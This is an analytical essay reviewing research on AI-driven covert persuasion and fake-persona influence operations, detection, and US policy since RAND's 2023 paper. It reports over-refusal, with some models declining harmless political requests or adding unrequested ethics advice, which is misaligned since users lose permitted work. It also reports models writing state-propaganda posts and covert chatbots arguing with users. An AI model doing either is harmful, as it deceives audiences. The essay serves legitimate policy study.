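Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

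The last row of the table matters most for fake accounts. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An account posing as a football fan would expose itself by sending 300 words of statistics in under a second, so an AI that has to pass as human loses the length and speed that gave it an advantage over people. It would still argue about as well as a coached debating champion, in as many conversations as the operator wanted and for almost no money. That supports RAND's claims about labour and cost, but not the idea that each persona would be unusually persuasive.

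In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading AI models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the most effective persuasion took place in long, fact-heavy conversations, and that it is unclear to what extent people would choose to have them. Social media users mostly see isolated posts. In the British study that Simon described, a conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single static message, depending on the model.

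Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views during ordinary use. They gave 3,160 participants a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

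Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect was likely smaller because users were exposed to less of the argument. The covert chatbot could argue only after the user raised the subject, and few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day. RAND's online friend seldom mentions politics, so its influence would be limited in a similar way.

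Concealing its purpose does have some value for a covert account. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and showing its instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues in the experiment. A label alone made little difference.

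Researchers at the University of Zurich ran covert AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's moderators called the experiment unauthorised, and its results circulated only as an anonymous extended abstract. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later study of the accounts' persuasive tactics, describes the experiment as discontinued. In any case, members of that forum have asked for an argument, so they are more like participants in a persuasion experiment than people scrolling past a stranger's remark.

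Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks why there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though AI can out-argue experts and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. The question is fair, but we can infer less from the lack of evidence about covert campaigns, because their operators try not to leave any.

### Tests of faked agreement

Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues tested RAND's central claim. In both studies, one AI made arguments to one person, and the researchers measured that person's own opinion. In RAND's scenario, the reader encounters what appear to be many people, and the first effect is on what the reader believes other people think. A reader could become convinced that most of the country disagrees with them without changing their own opinion.

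Some psychological research supports that mechanism. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which repeating a claim made people think it was both truer and more widely accepted. It also cites studies that link perceived consensus to changed attitudes towards climate change and to higher vaccination uptake. But in some experiments, a claim seemed more widely accepted even when a single source repeated it. If readers often mistake one source's repetition for wide agreement, an operator may not need thousands of lifelike personas to fake that agreement.

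The closest thing to a direct test is Dash and colleagues' own experiment. They used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase repeated posts from two real American disinformation campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and the other that a secret elite had profited from the pandemic. The paraphrasing made the wording 44% more varied and changed the meaning only slightly. They then divided 1,200 people into groups that saw the original repeated posts, the AI paraphrases or unrelated material.

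The paraphrases raised people's estimates of how many others believed the campaign's broad story by 1.73 on the study's measure. Identical posts raised them by 1.20, which was not statistically significant. Since operators could already copy and paste, the important figure for RAND's thesis is the difference between these two effects. It was only 0.53 and could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.487), but the confidence interval runs from about −1 to 2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a sizeable advantage for AI.

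On average, neither kind of post significantly changed whether people believed the claims. The stories were well known and politically charged, and belief in them was low to begin with. In exploratory analyses, the paraphrases had more effect on Republicans than on Democrats, and they raised perceived consensus more among people who knew less about the topic. An operator would probably have more success with an obscure local issue than with a famous conspiracy theory.

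Readers of the identical posts were no more likely to feel that somebody was trying to persuade them, although Dash and colleagues had also expected this effect. Copied text did make people less willing to share the posts, compared with the control group, while AI-written text had no significant effect on sharing. Ordinary readers seem fairly tolerant of copied text, so the main benefit of varied wording may be that it hides a campaign from platforms and investigators.

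This still doesn't test RAND's online friend, because participants saw a set of posts in one sitting, without the months of small talk that are supposed to make the friend credible. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the question, in which people would spend weeks in a community with a known share of AI personas and then estimate what the public thinks. Such an experiment would be ethically difficult, as the Zurich team found.

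### Why some researchers still worry

For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. Many had prepared for a flood of deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, with cartoonish or flattering pictures of politicians, partly to avoid legal trouble. Reviews of that year's elections elsewhere also found less AI deception than researchers had predicted. Kapoor and Narayanan tracked the 2024 cases through press reports. This method works much better for forged videos of politicians than for fake agreement, which reporters are less likely to notice.

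The interviewees in Taiwan worried less about individual lies than about distortion, meaning efforts to make some stories look more widespread and crowd out others. After a government alert mistranslated a satellite launch as a missile, bursts of posts varied by AI appeared. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared the technique to a denial-of-service attack, in which junk traffic overwhelms a website.

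Daepp and colleagues concluded that AI's main contribution was efficiency, not photorealism. AI helped propagandists work in more languages, turn text into video and avoid detection. An Indian influencer said captions had to vary because fact-checkers notice when everyone posts the same thing. Human workers still did the posting because their labour was cheap. Ethan Tu, who founded the Taiwanese forum PTT, had become suspicious of accounts that argued in Chinese there while also arguing in fluent English about American politics.

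This is good evidence of how people use the technology but much weaker evidence of how it affects audiences. The paper also overstates its case about those effects. It cites Dash and colleagues as showing that people are significantly more likely to see a true consensus in AI-varied posts than in copied ones, but that study found no statistically significant difference between the two.

Its explanation for the missing deepfakes is more useful. Politicians and influencers are careful because they have reputations to lose and can go to prison. Troll groups with disposable identities, and foreign operators generally, face little of that pressure, so candidates' restraint in 2024 is weak evidence about what a foreign state would do with fake accounts.

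Wack and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) compared articles from a website in a Russia-linked influence operation before and after it adopted generative AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the older ones. This is close to what RAND predicted about cost and scale. But the site posed as a news outlet, so the study offers little evidence about fake personas.

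In *Science* in 2026, Schroeder and colleagues made the argument closest to RAND's. They warned of "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI agents that maintain lasting identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to the people they interact with. They named false consensus as one of the main dangers. Their argument in effect updates the 3.0 thesis for models that can act on their own and, like RAND's paper, is a forecast.

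*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026), which Schroeder also co-wrote, describes a method that needs no fake people. An organiser sends an instruction through an app, AI writes a different post for each supporter in that supporter's own style, and the supporters publish the posts from their real accounts. The paper cites LogiVote, a commercial platform with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal, which generates comments for users to post as their own. The method hides the posts' common source from the audience. It also solves much of the distribution problem, because real supporters already have friends who read what they write. The paper's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure the method's effects, but it suggests that the lifelike persona, which RAND saw as the great advance, may be optional.

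### Can the alarm do harm?

Some critics worry that constant warnings about AI fakes will make people distrust real things. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of provenance labels, which confirm where a picture came from. The labels made people question doctored media, as intended, but some participants also disbelieved honest media that lacked provenance information. Suspicion of AI use has also hurt individuals. One American professor threatened to fail a whole class after asking ChatGPT whether it had written the students' work.

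The disclosure card experiment suggests that a warning can help when it is about a particular chatbot and arrives just before the conversation. General alarm about bots doesn't give people anything that specific to act on. The evidence on distrust comes from pictures and essays rather than fake accounts. With fake accounts, the equivalent mistake would be to dismiss real opponents as bots, and how often warnings cause people to do this is unknown.

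## Are defences being outpaced, and what became of RAND's recommendations?

Marcellino and colleagues wrote in 2023 that detection appeared to be "at a disadvantage at the moment", and they expected the technical problems to get worse as the models improved. But they thought it was too early for a definitive verdict. They also noted that offensive advantages have historically been temporary, so policymakers had no reason to give up.

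Detection can mean working out whether a machine wrote a text, or whether an account's owner is who they claim to be. Investigators can often answer the second question from the account's behaviour, whether a person or a machine writes its posts.

### Detecting text and detecting accounts

Reliable detection of AI text looks unlikely, at least for short posts. According to the RAND paper, the commercial detectors of 2023 and OpenAI's own were crude and easy to fool. People also did badly in a study of election disinformation from 13 models, telling AI text from human text only 42% of the time (cited in Olejnik 2025, *AI Propaganda factories with language models*). Even a perfect detector wouldn't settle the main question of whether a real person is behind a post, because real people also post AI-written text, as LogiVote's users do.

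Behavioural detection has done better. Ohlberg found in GoLaxy's leaked documents that Western platforms' ability to spot coordinated fake accounts had forced the company to switch from bulk automation to personas that imitate how ordinary people use social media. These are harder to link to one another, but they take more work, so the network is harder to enlarge. Platform detection therefore seems to have restored some of the cost of scaling up that RAND expected AI to remove. GoLaxy was short of money, though, and a richer operator might be less deterred by the extra work.

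Olejnik suggests that unusual consistency may also help identify AI personas, since real people's tone varies with the subject. He gave eight personas to four language models small enough to run on a good home computer, and had them reply to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView. Another copy of one of the four models scored the 11,520 replies for style, tone and political stance. The persona's description affected the replies more than the choice of model did, and the personas became more ideological when they had to answer a counter-argument. Olejnik didn't test on real accounts whether consistency helps identify AI personas.

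Some of the defenders' trouble has little to do with AI. *The GoLaxy Revelations*, a podcast by Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025), discussed reasons detection had become harder, including platforms' cuts to the teams that look for manipulation and a breakdown in cooperation between companies, researchers and government. Companies and governments could reverse both if they wanted to.

### The technical options

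Marcellino and colleagues made technical, policy and diplomatic recommendations. They offered them all as options for public discussion and said none was an easy choice. They thought every technical measure they could foresee in the near term fell short.

One option was to invest in better detection and in watermarks, hidden signals that show a model produced something. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make synthetic output detectable by machines. It also requires publishers to disclose deepfakes, and to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. The law can make honest companies label their output, but watermarking depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and a covert operator running one on its own computers has a strong incentive not to cooperate.

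Provenance records help identify genuine material rather than detect fakes. The RAND team suggested a shared public ledger that would show where an image or document came from and whether anyone had altered it. This could help with forged videos of politicians, such as those in Taiwan. It does much less against a fake account posing as a sports fan, because people don't expect proof of origin for casual comments about a game.

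The third option was to make fake accounts harder to open and quicker to remove. The RAND team reasoned that once good content was cheap to produce, accounts might become the new bottleneck. The trade-off is partly commercial, since stricter checks also put off real users. This recommendation has held up well. GoLaxy's difficulties on Facebook suggest that such barriers work, but they still seem low, since verifying an American account costs 26 cents. Ohlberg mentions a claim by X's head of product that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on that platform, though she doesn't vouch for the figure.

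Finally, the United States could restrict access to the hardware used to train AI models, as it had begun to do with China and Russia in 2022. Training a leading model takes a lot of computing power, and chips are easier to control than software. But Marcellino and colleagues doubted that the United States could keep chips from every hostile government, and thought a ban would do little about image generators. By 2025 a ban would have done little about text generators either, since Olejnik's models ran on ordinary consumer hardware. Chip controls may still slow the development of future Chinese models, but they don't stop people from using models they have already downloaded.

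### Do safeguards on the models help?

The RAND team deliberately left out a popular defence, training models to refuse propaganda work. They argued that guardrails on ChatGPT would not affect what Russia or the PLA did with their own countries' models, and that any defence had to assume generative AI would be "ubiquitous and unregulated globally". OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion in January 2023, when it summarised its joint report with Goldstein and colleagues. It expected propagandists to turn to open-source models even if companies restricted access to their best models.

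*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) gives us a better idea of how often models refuse. The researchers used a system that collects about a million items a week from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources, and picked out claims that would do harm if many people believed them. They then asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting the claims, using four kinds of request, none of which mentioned propaganda. They left out of the scoring any claims that a fact-check had found to be true.

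Quelle and colleagues counted a model as complying if its post kept the claim intact or made it worse. To check whether models were refusing particular claims or avoiding politics in general, the researchers also tested them with 50 harmless political facts and 50 well-supported facts that Beijing dislikes.

| Company | Harmful state-media claims | Harmless political facts | Facts critical of China |
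|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US, 3 models) | 9–13% | 70–72% | 55–83% |
| Moonshot (China, 1) | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| OpenAI (US, 3) | 44–54% | 95–97% | 77–82% |
| DeepSeek (China, 2) | 62–67% | 96% | 18–41% |
| Google (US, 3) | 63–78% | 97–100% | 90–97% |
| Meta (US, 1) | 66% | 91% | 86% |
| Z.ai (China, 1) | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Mistral (France, 3) | 88–91% | 95–97% | 94–98% |

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how it behaves. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied less than any of OpenAI's models. Mistral's French models complied most, and they invented extra details in more than 60% of their responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost always wrote a post but toned down the claim in 35% of cases. Simply asking for a post got the most compliance, so an operator wouldn't have needed any trick.

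Some of the caution was indiscriminate. Anthropic's models complied least with the state-media claims, but they also failed to comply with nearly a third of the requests about harmless facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so because it kept adding advice about journalistic ethics, which the scoring counted as weakening the post. The two DeepSeek models and Kimi K3 seemed to react to the subject of China, even when the claim was true. That would hardly hinder a Chinese propagandist, although a fake American account that never criticised Beijing might look odd.

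The test used only English requests, for which safeguards tend to be strongest, and relied on another AI model for scoring, which agreed with human judges 92% of the time. Quelle and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a refusal came from the model's training, which is kept when someone downloads the model, or from a filter on the company's servers, which isn't.

A bigger problem with refusals, for RAND's thesis, is that the personas in the 3.0 scenario mostly talk about restaurants, dogs and football, which no sensible safeguard would block. InfoOps Bench measures whether a model will promote a harmful claim, not whether it will write this kind of small talk. OpenAI's current models wrote the posts about harmless political facts at least 95% of the time, and small talk should be easier still. A person could then write the occasional political remark.

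Chinese operators' behaviour mostly supports RAND's premise. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead even though ChatGPT refused to plan it, and GoLaxy and its competitors have been building DeepSeek's models into their products.

But operators have also kept using American models, even though it exposes them. GBH (2025) reported that Chinese propagandists were using ChatGPT to write posts and comments, and performance reviews of that work, although Olejnik thought covert operators would avoid other people's servers because of the risk of discovery. Another Chinese operation had used it to write marketing material about itself. Safeguards on Western models can't stop a state, but the companies that run those models can catch careless operators and publish what they find. The RAND paper gave this benefit little attention, and these disclosures have since provided some of the best evidence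 available.

### Rules for platforms and users

RAND's first policy option was to require platforms to be more transparent and to give outside researchers access to their data. Researchers who see only public posts may miss signs of coordination that are visible to the platform. It is difficult to write such a law without giving the government a say over lawful speech, and RAND wanted any such law to protect civil liberties. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms. The United States has no comparable federal law.

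"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" called identity verification "potentially powerful (but complicated)". If opening an account required the kind of identity check that banks use, a network of 1,000 personas would need 1,000 real or stolen identities. That would directly reduce the advantage of scale. It would also endanger people who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as critics of their own government, including some of the dissidents whom Chinese operators harass.

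The benefit might also be smaller than it looks. An identity check shows that a person exists, but not who is paying them. The Russian front centre in Latin America employed real local people, who could have passed any such check. A universal requirement therefore doesn't seem worth its drawbacks, at least while platforms have less burdensome ways to make bulk registration harder.

The remaining policy options were military preparation, public education and public attribution, which means officially naming whoever is behind an operation. The RAND team wanted American forces to train for an environment full of AI propaganda and to rehearse how an enemy might use it. One of their examples, teaching troops to look for extra fingers in pictures, is already out of date. The work is evidently unfinished, since in 2026 the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense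 University, was still proposing a dedicated military centre to assess AI-enabled operations and identify who runs them.

### The offices that Washington closed

The US government has gone backwards on attribution. The RAND team expected attribution to become harder, as detection did, and also more important. In 2024 the United States had an apparatus for it. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), worked with the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency to publish regular updates debunking foreign propaganda, according to The Cipher Brief. CNN (2026) reported that the government had also hacked Russian and Iranian groups to blunt their influence on the 2024 election.

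The Trump administration dismantled most of this in 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had investigated foreign deception and shared information with state and local officials. In her order, quoted in WBHM's *Efforts to fight foreign influence and protect elections in question under Trump*, she said this would free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end the risk of "further weaponization". In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the closure as a return to free-speech principles, ASIS International reported.

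In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would also scale back the intelligence centre. In a fact sheet, her office accused the centre of censorship under the guise of fighting foreign influence. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that other offices took over many of the centre's duties and that the work is now fragmented. The Alliance for Securing Democracy called the centre the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign interference.

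The administration's objection has some merit. An official who warns a platform about foreign accounts may also end up pressing it about what Americans say, and RAND listed free speech against information security as one of the trade-offs. But closing the offices also ended the warnings. A narrower fix could have let officials publish what they know about foreign operators while barring them from asking platforms to remove posts.

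The effects were visible by the midterm elections of November 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, described weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, doubted that the American system could keep pace. The threat still drew attention in Washington, though. In July, President Trump used a televised address to warn of foreign attacks on election infrastructure and alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 election, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*

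These cuts probably hurt attribution more than detection. OpenAI, Vanderbilt, Taiwanese researchers and journalists found most of the recent Chinese cases without help from these offices. But they often can't prove who gave the orders, and a government with spies and intercepted messages has a much better chance of proving it. There is no public evidence so far that a foreign campaign succeeded because one of the offices was gone.

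### Talking to China, and America's own plans

RAND's diplomatic options started with dialogue, if necessary between academics and former officials rather than governments, to find out how each side saw the risks and whether both might accept some restraint. Beauchamp-Mustafaga went further in November 2023, after China announced that it opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries. In RAND's *Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI*, he called the announcement a lie and proposed asking Xi Jinping to sign a mutual pledge on the same terms. He expected China to break it, as it had broken an earlier promise on commercial hacking, but thought a broken pledge would make it easier to hold Beijing to account in public.

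In September 2026, Axios reported, the United States announced regular talks with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. That is more than the RAND team could count on in 2023. However, an incident channel is much more useful for accidents, which both sides want to contain, than for covert propaganda, which the government responsible would deny.

RAND also recommended that Washington share evidence with allies and watch Taiwan closely as China's testing ground. It suggested watching for Chinese models trained on Taiwanese text, such as posts from the forum PTT. Many people did watch Taiwan in 2026, but the findings came mainly from Taiwan's own government and universities and from the press.

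Arms control was the most speculative option. China and Russia have long said they favour limits on "information weapons", but attempts at cyber arms control had failed, and the RAND team suggested starting with smaller confidence-building measures. The obstacles look larger now, because inspectors can't count copies of a downloaded model the way they count missiles. Ohlberg's account of China's crowded market in opinion management also suggests that a treaty would have to bind many private companies.

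The last proposal was that the United States declare principles for using generative AI in influence operations, much as the State Department had done for military AI in February 2023. The RAND team thought a declaration would clarify American policy and perhaps encourage other countries to follow. They doubted it would reassure China or Russia, because neither trusts the United States.

RAND's later work for the Pentagon makes the proposal more awkward. *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) argues that the US military needs generative AI to defend against foreign campaigns and "to mount such campaigns where appropriate". The researchers interviewed 18 experts and held a workshop with 24 people from military influence units, according to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence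 Activities to Leverage Generative AI*. They found too little investment and no overall plan, and recommended buying AI faster, training staff and writing guidelines for using AI output.

American military "influence activities" include a lot of ordinary persuasion and analysis, so this isn't a proposal to create millions of fake online personas. RAND's 2025 summary also describes AI more modestly than the 2023 paper did, as "a tool, not the answer" that mainly multiplies what influence staff can already do. Still, The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) reported that US Special Operations Command wanted machine learning to create and distribute propaganda overseas, and to "suppress dissenting arguments".

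A declaration renouncing AI-run influence operations would therefore be false, or soon become false. The United States could still promise something narrower, such as never using fake personas in another country's elections. A related rule already makes a senior Pentagon official responsible for keeping Americans from being exposed to material meant for foreign audiences. Extending some of that protection to foreigners would require the military to give up a capability it is trying to buy, which is probably why such a promise would be taken more seriously than general principles.
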